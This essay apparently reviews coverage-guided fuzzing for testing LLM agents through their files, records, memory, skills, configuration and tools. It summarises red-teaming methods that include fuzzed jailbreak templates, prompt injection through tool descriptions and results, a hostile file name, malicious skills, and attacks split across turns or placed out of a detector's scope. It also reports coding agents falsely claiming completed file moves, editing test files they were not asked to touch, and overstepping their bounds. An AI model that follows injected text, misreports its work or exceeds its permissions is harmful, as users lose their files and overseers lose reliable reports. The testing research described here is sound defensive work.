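# Coverage-guided fuzzing of LLM agents through their tools, files and environment

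## How fuzzing works, and what changes when the target is an agent

Fuzzing is an automated method of testing software. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a target on altered inputs and records which of them make it fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer also measures which parts of the target each input reaches, and it keeps the inputs that reach something new to alter further. Fuzzing dates from the late 1980s, and developers use it mostly to find crashes and security holes in ordinary programs.

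Since about 2023, researchers have also applied fuzzing to large language models (LLMs) and then to LLM agents. An agent is an LLM that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it ends the task. Its behaviour depends on the user's request and on the environment state, which consists of the files, records, tools, memory and settings it encounters. A fuzzer can alter any part of this state, whereas input-level red-teaming searches for failures by changing only what the user says.

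### The coverage-guided loop

A fuzzer starts from a corpus, which is a set of test cases that it keeps and draws on. Each test case in it is a seed. For an image viewer the seeds might be a few small, valid pictures. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, the documentation of the fuzzer usually known as AFL, describes the cycle that most later tools follow. Without the housekeeping, it runs like this:

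1. Choose a seed from the corpus.
2. Apply a mutation operator, which is a rule for altering a seed (flip a bit, cut out a block, splice two files). The result is a mutant.
3. Run the target on the mutant.
4. Compare the coverage of this run with everything that earlier runs reached.
5. If the run reached something new, add the mutant to the corpus.
6. Apply the oracle, the rule or judge that decides whether a run failed, and save the mutant if it did.

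The fuzzer repeats these steps until the campaign (one complete fuzzing effort) has used up its budget of runs or time.

A coverage-guided fuzzer adds inputs to its corpus when they reach new code, and most of them never cause a failure. Suppose a parser checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and continues only if each has a particular value. Random guessing gets all four right about once in 256⁴ tries, or 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first mutant with the correct first byte, because the parser then goes on to a comparison that no earlier run had reached. It then mutates that input to find the second byte, and so on. Each of the four searches takes about 256 tries, for a total of roughly a thousand. In practice the total is several times higher, because many mutations change the wrong byte.

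Fuzzers for ordinary software usually measure coverage in edges. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2021) defines a basic block as a straight run of instructions with one way in and one way out, and an edge as a passage from one block to another. Of the 27 fuzzers it surveys, 25 track edges and 26 count how often each block or edge runs. AFL sorts those counts into eight coarse ranges, so a loop that runs five times instead of three counts as new, but six times instead of five does not. With exact counts, every extra turn of a loop would add another useless seed to the corpus. This approach is called greybox testing because the fuzzer gets some internal signal from the target but no full account of how it works. Even with that signal, fewer than one test case in 10,000 adds coverage, so the method depends on each run taking very little time and compute.

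### From random characters to rewritten prompts

The first fuzzer used no feedback from the programs it tested. Barton Miller assigned the problem as a project in his operating-systems class in autumn 1988, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*. The idea came from a stormy night when telephone line noise added stray characters to one researcher's commands and standard programs crashed. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then fed streams of random characters to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On the six systems where they tested more than one program, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. They used a crude oracle, under which a program failed if it crashed or looped forever and passed otherwise, even if its output made no sense.

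AFL, released in 2013, added the coverage signal, but random input is still useful. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran random fuzzing and AFL++, a successor of AFL, on ten Linux utilities, each in a human-written and an AI-written version. They counted 24 distinct failures. AFL++ found ten crashes and seven hangs. Random fuzzing found four of the same hangs and seven crashes that AFL++ missed, though three of those crashes were in a program that the AFL++ set-up could not run.

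When researchers applied the fuzzing loop to language models, the input became a prompt. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is based on AFL. Its seeds were 77 human-written jailbreak templates, texts that people wrap around a forbidden question to get a chatbot to answer it. Flipping bits in English produces nonsense, so ChatGPT mutated the templates using five operators: write a similar template, cross two templates, expand, shorten, and rephrase. A small classifier trained on hand-labelled answers served as the oracle and matched the human labels in 96% of the validation cases.

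GPTFuzzer differs from AFL at step 5 because it keeps a mutant only if the attack worked, and it doesn't measure coverage. In the four-byte parser example, it would discard an input that matched only the first three bytes. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives seeds some partial credit in a related problem, finding prompts that override an application's own instructions. Its preparation stage applies every operator to every seed, tries the mutants against several defences and ranks the seeds by their share of successes. A focus stage then spends most of the budget on the highest-ranked seeds. The partial credit still depends only on successful attacks. Both tools also work on a single exchange of text, so there is no environment for a fuzzer to alter.

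Fuzzing of conventional software already extends to the program's environment. In the preprint *Finding Bug-Inducing Program Environments*, Mirzamomen and Böhme (2023) observe that some bugs appear only under certain files, databases or settings, whatever the input. Their tool, AFLChaos, intercepts a program's calls to the operating system, copies each resource the program opens, and supplies altered copies on later runs. Each seed therefore consists of an input and one copy of every resource the program touched, and the fuzzer can alter a resource, swap in a variant it kept earlier, or replace the input. Across seven network servers, AFLChaos reached 7% more branches than AFLNet, the input-only fuzzer it builds on. It also found 13 bugs that AFLNet missed, spread across five of the servers.

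### One run of an agent

The same pairing suits an agent. Write *q* for the request, *E₀* for the environment state at the start, *A* for the agent (the model, its standing instructions and the code of the loop) and *ω* for chance, which comes in mainly because a model samples its words at random from a probability distribution. One run is then

(*τ*, *E*ₙ) = run(*A*, *q*, *E₀*, *ω*)

where *τ* is the trajectory, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results, and *E*ₙ is the state that the agent leaves behind. Inside the run, at step *i*, the agent picks a tool call from *q* and everything it has read so far. The tool acts on *Eᵢ*, returns a result, and leaves *Eᵢ₊₁*. An alteration of *E₀* can therefore influence the agent's choices only through text that the agent comes to read. If the agent never opens a record, altering that record tests nothing, which is also why AFLChaos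 copies only the resources that a program has opened.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment on these lines, with settings for an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The state in each setting consists of objects such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, which tools read and change. A user task supplies the request and an injection task supplies the attacker's goal. Some places in the state, such as an email body, have a slot for the attacker's text. Ordinary code compares the state before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The first version paired 97 user tasks with the injection tasks of the same setting, which gave 629 cases; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a preprint, reports over 900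 combinations. AgentDojo provides the seeds and oracles that a fuzzer needs, but it is not itself a fuzzer, because it runs through a fixed set of pairs and doesn't measure coverage.

A tester can alter such a run in five places:

- the request itself;
- the content that the agent reads, such as files, emails, web pages and database records;
- the tools, meaning their descriptions, their results and their errors;
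- the memory that the agent carries over from earlier sessions;
- the settings that govern the task or the agent's permissions.

Where hostile text is inserted matters even when the text stays the same. In the preprint *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo with hostile text in a tool's result and with the same text in the tool's description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the text moved, so a test of one place is a poor guide to which model is safer. At the extremes, Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases with the text in the result and 74.6% with it in the description, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. For the median model, the attack's success rate in the worse of the two places was only 1.4 percentage points higher than in the tool result.

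Changing one part of the input at a time also helps. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), a preprint on agents with persistent memory, defines a seed as a memory state plus a query and changes only one of the two in each mutant, so the tester can trace a difference in behaviour to its cause.

### Hostile and ordinary alterations

Some alterations simulate an attack. In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the agent reads material that contains a hidden instruction and follows it as if the user had given it. Both are possible because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, has no formal way to tell them apart.

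Other alterations need no attacker. Records go stale, files go missing, and a tool may return half a list without a warning. Fuzzing has long included such faults. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) simulated a machine that had run out of memory and crashed almost half of the programs they tried that way. These faults differ from attacks in origin rather than content, since a file may go missing by accident or because someone removed it. This difference affects the oracle more than the search. The tester can look for the attacker's goal in the final state after a planted instruction, but an ordinary fault has no such goal, so the tester has to work out what a sensible agent would have done.

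### An agent that cleans up logs

Suppose a user asks an agent, "Free up disk space by removing old logs." The log folder holds six files, aged 3, 12, 29, 45, 70 and 90 days. The company keeps its logs for 30 days, a number stored in a retention setting. The agent has two tools. The listing tool returns the retention setting, followed by the name and age of every file, and the delete tool removes one file by name. In a good run, the agent lists the folder, deletes the three files older than 30 days, and reports back.

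| Mutant | What changes | What a good run does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The user writes that the disk is nearly full and asks for a quick clear-out of old logs | Deletes the same three files |
| Setting (ordinary) | The retention setting is missing | Asks the user for the limit and deletes nothing |
| Tool (ordinary) | The listing tool leaves out the ages | Looks for another source for the ages, or asks |
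| Content (hostile) | Someone has given the 12-day-old file a name that reads as an order to empty the folder | Deletes the same three files and treats the name as a name |

The reworded request has the same right answer as the original. The two ordinary faults change the right answer without changing the request, so no rewording of *q* will produce either of them.

Suppose the agent finds the setting missing, assumes a limit of one week, and deletes five files. The fuzzer reduces each run to a signature, a short summary it uses to decide whether the run is new. If the signature is the sequence of tool names, one listing followed by five deletions is new, so the fuzzer adds the mutant to the corpus whether or not anyone has judged the run a failure.

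### Three difficulties

That signature had to be improvised because an agent has no obvious measure of code coverage. AFL's compiler can add probes to the tools and to the loop that calls the model, but the loop runs much the same lines on every step. The choice between deleting three files and five happens inside the model, which runs nearly the same arithmetic whatever the text, so the edges covered in the code barely reflect it. Testers have to count something else, such as tool calls, and each substitute misses some differences in behavior. For example, an agent that deletes the three *newest* logs produces the same sequence of tool names as the good run.

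Even when *q*, *E₀* and *A* are fixed, *ω* can change the trajectory from run to run, so the mutation may not be what caused a new signature. This variation can also hide failures. If an agent deletes a wrong file in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and ten runs still have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all missing it. Ordinary fuzzing has a milder version of this problem. Shafique and colleagues could not reproduce some of the failures that AFL++ reported, because those failures depended on timing or the state of the machine, so they replayed every report before counting it. Replaying a text utility takes very little compute, but an agent's run takes many calls to a model. The GPTFuzzer experiments used more than 300 million tokens (the word-pieces by which providers bill) on queries to ChatGPT, even with one exchange per test and no tools. At that scale,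 one useful test in 10,000 is too low a yield for an agent fuzzer.

An agent's failures rarely cause a crash. AFL detects a fault when a fatal signal from the operating system kills the program, but an agent that has emptied the log folder ends normally and may well report success. For ordinary software, Zalewski suggests building a sanity check into the target and making it abort when the check fails, for instance when two libraries give different answers to the same calculation. This lets the fuzzer detect faults that wouldn't otherwise cause a crash. AgentDojo checks agents in a similar way, by comparing states. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a second language model as the judge, partly because a successful injection might hijack that model too. But code tests only the conditions that its programmer thought of, so a check that the three old logs are gone will pass an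 agent that deleted all six.

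## Changing files, records, memory and settings

A mutation operator for an agent's environment needs a rule for changing the state and a statement of how the correct behaviour changes with it. A fuzzer for image viewers can flip bits at random because a viewer should survive any file, but no such simple standard applies to an agent. If a tester scrambles the log folder until nobody could tell which files are old, the tester can't count it as a failure when the agent deletes the wrong ones. Random damage also tends to waste runs because, as the greybox-testing preprint *VeriGrey* (2026) points out, an agent simply rejects malformed input.

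### What makes a mutant valid

Software testers call such a statement a metamorphic relation. It specifies how the results of two related runs should compare, so the tester does not have to work out the full correct result of either. The preprint *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines the relation over the state the agent leaves behind. For example, two wordings of a request form a pair if both should end with the same meeting in the calendar, whatever tool calls the agent makes. The same idea applies to changes in the environment. When an operator turns *E₀* into *E₀′*, its relation defines which final states are acceptable for the mutant, given those acceptable for the seed.

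A relation is only useful if the mutant itself is sound, and many aren't. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, a preprint on how agents handle contradictory information, generated more than 1,000 candidate tasks and kept 238 after human screening, fewer than one in four. Their reviewers required that

- the facts and database entries were correct;
- the instructions, the planted conflict, the tool results and the expected behaviour fitted together;
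- the task contained one conflict that a reader could identify;
- the agent could reach the evidence it needed;
- no accidental ambiguity or further conflict had crept in;
- the task was not malformed, trivial or a duplicate.

When reviewers weren't sure an agent could reach the evidence, they ran the task to find out. Most of these conditions also apply to other resources, though the tester has to check different things for each.

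| Resource | Operator | Right behaviour after the change | What the tester checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File content | Change a figure in some documents and leave it in others | Point out the discrepancy | The two figures cannot both be right, and the agent can open both |
| File format | Convert a document to another format | Same result as before | The conversion lost nothing that the task needs |
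| File names, links and permissions | Rename a file, put a link in its place, or lock it | Same result, or a report that the file was out of reach | The tools show the new name, the link or the refusal |
| Database values | Make one field disagree with what the user said | Ask before acting | The mismatch is too large to be a typing error |
| Related records | Put an outdated record beside the current one | Use the current one | Dates or status fields show which is current |
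| Memory | Update or delete a stored fact, or change an unrelated one | New answer, no answer, or same answer | The memory system has carried out the change |
| Skills | Plant a hostile instruction in an add-on | Same result as before | An agent can complete the task when the plant is absent |
| Configuration | Remove a setting, or make two settings conflict | Follow the stated order of priority, or ask | The agent can see the gap or the conflict |

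### Files

Replacing a number is a simple operator that can test a lot. The preprint *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) tests agents that do due diligence by reading folders of documents and writing a report of warning signs. The researchers picked figures that recur across the documents and changed each one in only some of the folders. They planted 73 such conflicts in 11 tasks without changing the instructions. A specification for each conflict lists the two values, where each one appears, and the equivalent ways of writing it. The agents never see the specifications or the grading rules. A report passes if it flags the discrepancy, says that someone has to reconcile the figures, and compares them accurately.

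The researchers planted the conflicts themselves, so they know exactly what a good report should contain. However, they grade five to seven conflicts against a single report, whereas Lyu and colleagues insist on one conflict per task. Using one report for several conflicts requires fewer runs, but an agent that reports the four most serious conflicts and omits a fifth may well have noticed the fifth too.

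Another operator changes a file's format but not its content. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a preprint on document workflows, uses the principle that a change of format should not change the substance of the output. This test is unreliable if the conversion loses content. For example, converting a spreadsheet to plain text can drop its hidden columns, and an agent that then misses a figure in one of them has not made a mistake.

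Names, links and permissions affect how an agent gets at a file. The log file whose name reads as an order is an example of an operator that changes names. A symbolic link is an entry that points to a file somewhere else. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on security testing, lists links among the ways an agent can get out of the folder that should confine it. Deleting a link normally removes only the link, but writing to it changes the file it points to, so the right behaviour depends on the operation. The tools also have to show which entries are links. In a listing that gives only names and ages, like the one in the log example, a link looks like any other file. An agent that is blocked by a locked file should usually report it. If the agent removes the lock without permission, it has failed even if it completes the task.

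### Test cases from bug reports

Testers can also base their operators on failures that users have already encountered. In the preprint *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) start from 400 GitHub reports about the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, filed between July 2025 and January 2026. They prioritized bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and kept only reports with enough evidence, such as a transcript, to reconstruct what the agent did. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to move the files in a folder into a new subfolder. The agent claimed that it had already done so, listed the folder, found files still there and tried again. Later it said that it had lost the files and couldn't find them, though it had no evidence that they were gone, and suggested looking in the Recycle Bin.

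The researchers drew two kinds of building block from these reports. An *interaction pattern* is a workflow, such as changing a folder, checking the result and repairing any mismatch. An *action type* is an operation to stress-test within a workflow, such as reorganising files so that the user can still recover them. The 47 patterns and 128 action types give 6,016 possible pairs. A language model screened these and kept 647 (about 11%) in which the action fits the workflow, the steps make a coherent task, and a failure would show up in the recorded commands or files.

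A language model then turned each pair into one concrete task. Each of the 647 tasks starts from a fresh copy of the same repository, Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. A task's steps run in one session because later steps use what earlier ones produced. In one task, the agent had to run some tests, write two report files, delete one of them and check that the other was still there. In the recorded run, the agent deleted the file, then ran the tests again, which recreated it. It then tried to edit one of the repository's own test files, though it had not been asked to.

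Dai and colleagues ran the whole set once on each of five combinations of agent and model, a total of 3,235 runs, for just over $2,100. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 anomalies. Two of the researchers reviewed the evidence for each and confirmed 642, or 40.8%. The confirmed share ranged from 23.1% for Claude Code with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 59.9% for Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Of the confirmed anomalies, 368 were minor, 140 were failures to produce the required output or end state, and 134 were critical, or about one for every 24 runs. The critical class includes agents overstepping their bounds. When the researchers reran the critical cases, more than 90% of the anomalies recurred.

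Six in ten flags from the automatic checks are false, so the checks are useful mainly for narrowing down what a person has to read. The researchers also chose small models to save money, so the counts are little evidence of how the strongest coding agents would behave.

ABTest is presented as a fuzzing framework, but it runs a fixed batch of cases without coverage feedback. It also changes little of the starting state. Every case begins with the same repository, so unusual conditions arise mostly because the instructions lead the agent to create them. Among the action types, nesting folders until the path becomes very long accounted for 13 confirmed anomalies, writing a result without overwriting an existing file for 14, and running a command under conflicting environment settings for 13. Among the workflow patterns, the one that touches restricted paths accounted for 17. A fuzzer that altered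 *E₀* could set up such conditions directly and wouldn't lose a run whenever the agent failed to create them.

### Database records

The preprint *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of conflict in records for agents that answer questions about a company's chats, emails, reports and slides. Records conflict across sources when two documents give different versions of the same information, and across time when one record has gone through several revisions. A later revision normally replaces an earlier one, so the agent should use it. When two undated sources disagree, the agent has no basis for choosing between them and should say so.

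Lyu and colleagues start with a consistent database and instruction, then alter one of them to create a conflict. In the personal-assistant tasks, they insert an expired and an active record for the same contact, and the simulated user asks for the expired one. The agent should compare the contact list with the contact history to work out which record is valid before it sends anything. In the retail tasks, the user gives an email address that belongs to a real account and a name that doesn't match it, and the agent has to resolve the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything. Other tasks contain a false statement about the world, such as that sushi comes from Korea, which the agent should correct. Only the personal-assistant tasks change the stored records; the others change what the user says, although the agent still has to read a record to see the problem in the retail tasks.

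The forged names in the retail tasks are deliberately unlike the real ones, because a near match would test whether the agent accepts a misspelled name, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should.

Across nine models, success rates after human checking ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini-3-flash-preview in the personal-assistant tasks, and from 12% for gpt-oss-120b to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the retail tasks. The same Gemini model scored only 7% on false statements about the world, so a good score on conflicting records doesn't imply a good score on other conflicts. Each figure is based on one run per task. The scoring requires the agent to detect the conflict explicitly, so an agent that used the right record without mentioning the conflict could fail despite doing no harm.

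### Stored memory

With memory, a tester can state the right answer for each operator quite precisely. U-Fuzz, the tool presented in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, looks for cases where the stored facts are all correct but the agent misuses them. Its seeds pair a memory state *M* with a query *q*. An agent builds up the memory through ordinary use over a long series of conversations. U-Fuzz copies the memory at chosen points, or replays the conversations in a separate session if the memory system doesn't allow copying. It then adds a query whose answer may depend on the memory.

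Each seed has two records. One lists what the operators need: the person or thing the query asks about, other items the memory could support an answer about, and items it certainly doesn't contain. The other is a reference (*a*, *E⁺*, *E⁻*), where *a* is the expected answer, *E⁺* is the stored evidence for it, and *E⁻* is evidence that a change has made invalid. If the memory supports no answer, *a* is ⊥. The part of U-Fuzz that creates and selects mutants has no access to the reference, so the failures it is supposed to find can't guide its search.

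Three operators change the query and three change the memory. The examples below follow the paper's own.

| Operator | Example | Right answer for the mutant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the query | "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" becomes "Where does Emma live?" | Same as before |
| Ask about something else in memory | Emma's home becomes Bob's home | Bob's home |
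| Ask about something not in memory | The owner of Project Orion becomes its budget code | ⊥ |
| Update a fact | Emma moves from Chicago to Seattle | Seattle; the Chicago record joins *E⁻* |
| Delete a fact | The record of Emma's home disappears | ⊥, if no other record gives it |
| Change an unrelated fact | The memory gains a note that Bob prefers skiing | Same as before |

U-Fuzz may use a language model to phrase a new query, but not to choose what to change, and the model's judgement alone isn't enough to make a mutant valid. Each mutation operator has its own checks. For a reworded query, U-Fuzz re-extracts the person, attribute and time and checks that they haven't changed. For a question that the memory can't answer, it uses only invented or private details, such as Project Orion, because the answering model might have learned a public fact in training and could answer correctly without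 the memory. An update is valid once the memory system treats the new value as current. A deletion must remove every record that supports the fact, because otherwise ⊥ would be the wrong reference answer.

U-Fuzz completes all these checks before the run. When a memory system hides its contents, U-Fuzz accepts a change only if an operation log, a success message or a management screen confirms it. It never asks the agent whether it still remembers the fact, because the answer would depend on the behaviour being tested.

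The seed and its mutant then run on separate copies of the memory, because a query can cause the agent to store something. Each pair differs in one respect, but U-Fuzz uses the mutants it keeps as seeds for the next round, so after several rounds a case can differ greatly from the conversation it came from.

The researchers tested four memory systems, Mem0, A-Mem, Graphiti and MemOS, on two collections of long conversations. On LoCoMo, with 8,000 runs per campaign, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 (Mem0) to 73 (A-Mem) distinct failures. On LongMemEval-S, with 4,000 runs, it found 40 to 66. Depending on the memory system, the best of four simpler strategies found 28 to 36 on LoCoMo and 26 to 39 on LongMemEval-S. Even with U-Fuzz, fewer than 2% of runs produced a new failure.

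U-Fuzz found fewer failures on LoCoMo when the researchers removed any one of its six operators. Among the query operators, asking about something else in memory mattered most. Updates and deletions mattered more on Graphiti, which stores memory as a graph, than on Mem0. Changing an unrelated fact had a smaller effect, as expected, because that operator mainly serves as a control.

These counts include more than wrong answers. After an update, U-Fuzz records a failure as soon as the outdated record ranks above the current one among the retrieved memories. Some memory systems keep old records on purpose, and a model that reads both may still answer "Seattle". A smaller experiment on Mem0 and Graphiti, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the models, avoided this ambiguity by hiding the retrieved memories and judging only the final responses. With 2,000 runs each, U-Fuzz still found more failures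 than random mutation or a language model inventing its own test cases, but it could no longer distinguish between an agent retrieving the wrong memory and misusing the right one.

### Skills and configuration

A skill is an add-on, often written by a third party, that gives an agent new abilities. Skills, configuration files and memory persist between sessions, so a change to any of them can affect later, unrelated tasks. Ma and colleagues test this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on its user's computer.

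ASEval begins with harmless workflows. Language models write workspace files and a conversation of several turns in which a user asks for ordinary work, such as reviewing documents or administering a system. The tool checks that the set-up commands are well formed, that the files mentioned in the conversation exist and that the web addresses work. It then builds each workspace in isolation and discards those that fail. These checks left 742 harmless seeds. Another model call makes a seed risky by altering the user's messages or by replacing what a tool returns when the agent opens a particular file or page.

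Of the 1,512 risky cases, 786 use techniques that others had developed against chatbots. The remaining 726 use operators that Ma and colleagues designed for agents, in three families:

- *Cross-turn fragmentation* spreads a harmful goal over several turns, so that no single message contains it.
- *Detection-scope evasion* places it in something the agent consults, such as a project document, a skill, a configuration file or a stored memory, while the user's messages remain harmless.
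- *Benign-context concealment* puts a harmful step among ordinary ones, or relies on a vague request that the agent may carry too far.

In the evasion family, the legitimate task stays the same, so the relation is simply that the agent should do what it did before. A vague request is harder to judge. If a user asks the agent to clean up a workspace, the tester has to decide how much deletion the request allows before calling the result a failure.

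The harmless seeds also serve as a control. Most of the eleven models tested in OpenClaw completed more than 90% of them, and GPT-5.4 completed 85%, so broken workspaces explain few of the failures. Each case was run three times. On average, the chatbot techniques triggered the intended harm in at least one run in 22.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the agent-specific operators. They triggered it in all three runs in 8.9% and 21.8% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.4 was the safest model on the first measure, but its rate still rose from 4.2% with the chatbot techniques to 15.2% with the agent-specific operators.

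Many of the agent-specific operators change only the user's messages, so that rise does not show the effect of changing the environment alone. Cases with hostile content spread over several turns succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 40.9% when it was in a single user message and 13.6% when it was in a single tool result. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents give more weight to their users than to tool results, and they note that OpenClaw adds protective instructions to tool results. In some cases the agent may also never have opened the altered object. Persistent state can still be a serious weakness. Even with GPT-5.4, a third of the agent-specific cases involving malicious skills succeeded.

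Other researchers alter an agent's settings to check whether an existing set of tests detects deliberately planted faults, which is mutation testing in the older sense. *AgentAssay* (2026), a preprint, changes one component of an agent at a time, such as its prompt, tools or model. The preprint *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) defines fourteen operators for multi-agent systems, which change who may delegate to whom, which tools each agent may use, what the restrictions forbid and what the instructions say. If an agent does something forbidden after its restrictions are removed, the planted fault is the cause. A fuzzer can therefore borrow these operators only for settings that a real deployment might have and under which a sensible agent could still behave well.

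### Three operators on the log folder

The log-cleaning agent works on six files, aged 3, 12, 29, 45, 70 and 90 days, with a 30-day limit. In the seed, it should delete the three oldest. Suppose it can also read notes from earlier sessions.

| Operator | Change | Check before the run | Expected safe behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | The system refuses to delete the 45-day-old file | The delete tool returns a clear refusal | Deletes the 70- and 90-day-old files, reports the refusal and leaves the permissions alone |
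| Conflicting records | A further retention record gives 60 days, and neither record has a date | The listing tool returns both records | Deletes at most the 70- and 90-day-old files and asks which limit applies |
| Memory update | An old note says that nobody needs the 90-day-old file; a newer one says that an audit does | The memory system treats the newer note as current | Deletes the 45- and 70-day-old files and keeps the 90-day-old one |

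The conflict allows more than one acceptable outcome. The 70- and 90-day-old files are past both limits, so the agent may delete them at once or delete nothing until it has the answer. A tester who accepts only one of these will report correct behavior as a failure. Small details also change the relation. If the 60-day record carried a later date and clearly replaced the other, the agent should keep the 45-day-old file without asking.

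All three mutants can end with exactly two deletions. A check that only counts the remaining files would pass an agent that ignored the audit and deleted the 70- and 90-day-old files.

### No combined system yet

No published system appears to use coverage feedback to alter files, databases, tools and configurations together. U-Fuzz gets feedback from the memories an agent retrieves, but changes only queries and memory. ABTest and ASEval work with whole workspaces, but don't use the results of one run to choose the next. *ToFu* (2026), a preprint, applies coverage-guided fuzzing to an agent's tools one at a time, with inputs that fit each tool's declared format.

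The closest match is *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on applications in which several agents cooperate. A seed consists of the task, the model settings and the order in which the agents start. FLARE picks an agent and may change its temperature (how much chance enters its choice of words), swap its model for one from another family, or do both. It may also shuffle the starting order, unless the developers fixed that order, because a shuffled version would then no longer be a fair test of the application. If a mutant raises coverage, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same seed and the same kind of change again. Mutation leaves the task unchanged, because a new task would need a new specification of correct behaviour. In the earlier notation, FLARE changes the agent *A* but not the files and records in *E₀*.

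Some fuzzers for ordinary software already alter more than the input. AFLChaos also alters a program's resources, and ItyFuzz, a fuzzer for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), alters both the transactions and the saved state. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), ItyFuzz finds bugs that changes to the input alone cannot reveal. For agents, the harder part is keeping the mutants valid when several resources change at once. In the log folder example, the locked file and the conflicting limits are each a fair test alone. When they are combined, a careful agent stops to ask about the 45-day-old file, so the test never shows how it handles the lock.

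## Changing tools and following data between them

Files and records reach an agent only through its tools, so a faulty tool can spoil a run even when every stored fact is correct. For the log-cleaning agent, this could happen in four ways:

- *A tool's description misleads the model.* The description of the listing tool doesn't mention that it counts a file's age from its creation, so the agent deletes an old log that a program still writes to.
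- *A tool's output is wrong, late or cut short.* The listing tool returns four of the six files without a warning.
- *A tool's code is unsafe when the model passes on untrusted text.* The delete tool pastes the file name into a system command, so whoever chose the name can run a command of their own.
- *Two safe tools are unsafe in sequence.* One tool saves a web page to a file and another runs a file. Used one after the other, they run a stranger's code.

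### Requests that expose faulty documentation

An agent's model usually sees a tool's documentation but not its code. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025, preprint) searches for user requests that go wrong because the documentation leaves something out, describes too narrow a use, or doesn't match what the tool does.

Some of these requests make the tool fail with an error. To find them, ToolFuzz first fuzzes the tool on its own. AFL ran on one agent tool for several hours without producing any input that an agent might realistically send, so ToolFuzz reads the required format from the tool's code and fills it with plausible words, numbers and addresses. In the paper's main example, a map-search tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. The fuzzer finds a long address that triggers the error. ToolFuzz then instructs the agent's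 model to call the tool with that address, and drops the case if the model refuses because the input breaks a documented rule. Otherwise, a model writes a natural request containing the address. The case counts only if the agent triggers the same kind of tool error when it handles that request.

Other requests produce a wrong answer but no error. To find these, ToolFuzz writes several versions of the same question, assuming that a well-documented tool should give the same result for all of them. The map tool found ten results for supermarkets near "SJ USA" but none for grocery stores near San Jose. ToolFuzz flags a set of versions only if the agent's tool calls differ, the tool's results differ, and a language model finds the agent's answer too different from an answer the model generated itself.

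Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 tools from LangChain, a library for building agents, and 35 tools they wrote themselves. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct tool errors with 3,297 requests. Two simpler methods, in which GPT-4o wrote test requests from the documentation with or without the source code, found about as many errors (42 and 38) but needed far more requests (20,440 and 28,824).

The advantage was larger for wrong answers. Manual inspection confirmed that 622 of the 1,156 requests ToolFuzz flagged were real failures, compared with 15 and 11 for the simpler methods. The other 534 (46%) were false alarms. Several wordings of one question can expose the same gap in the documentation, so the 622 failures probably reflect far fewer separate faults.

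One such gap was in a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When asked for papers from 2020, an agent found one from 2024 because the documentation didn't explain how to search by date. After the researchers added the syntax, the agent found a paper from 2020. They also had a language model use the failing requests to rewrite other tools' documentation. On a set of file-management tasks, the success rate of an agent with a terminal tool rose from 21.5% to 30.4%, while a rewrite made without the failing requests reached 25.4% at best. For a second set of tools, the rate rose from 22.2% to 33.4%, but a rewrite made without the failing requests reached 31.9%.

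### Aiming at a dangerous operation

Directed fuzzing starts from a target in the code. *Locus* (2025) defines it as searching for inputs that lead the program to a particular state, such as an array index that is out of bounds. *PBFuzz* (2025) separates the conditions an input must satisfy to reach the vulnerable code from those it must satisfy to trigger the fault. A directed fuzzer favours mutants that come closer to the target, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer favours any that reach something new.

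The tester therefore has to know the targets in advance. Running a system command is an obvious target, but deleting the 12-day-old log is not, because the delete tool would be working exactly as documented.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), a paper from the USENIX Security conference, apply the directed approach to agents. Their tool, AgentFuzz, looks for *sinks*, operations that can do harm if an attacker controls what goes into them, such as running text as code or querying a database. From each sink it traces the calls in the agent's code backwards. A language model infers from the names of the functions what the tool is for and writes a request that should make the agent use it. AgentFuzz runs the request and gives it a score:

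*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − *P*

*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match those leading to the sink. The distance *x* is the length of the shortest path in the code to the sink from any function that ran. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same path, which keeps the search from getting stuck. AgentFuzz next mutates the request with the highest score.

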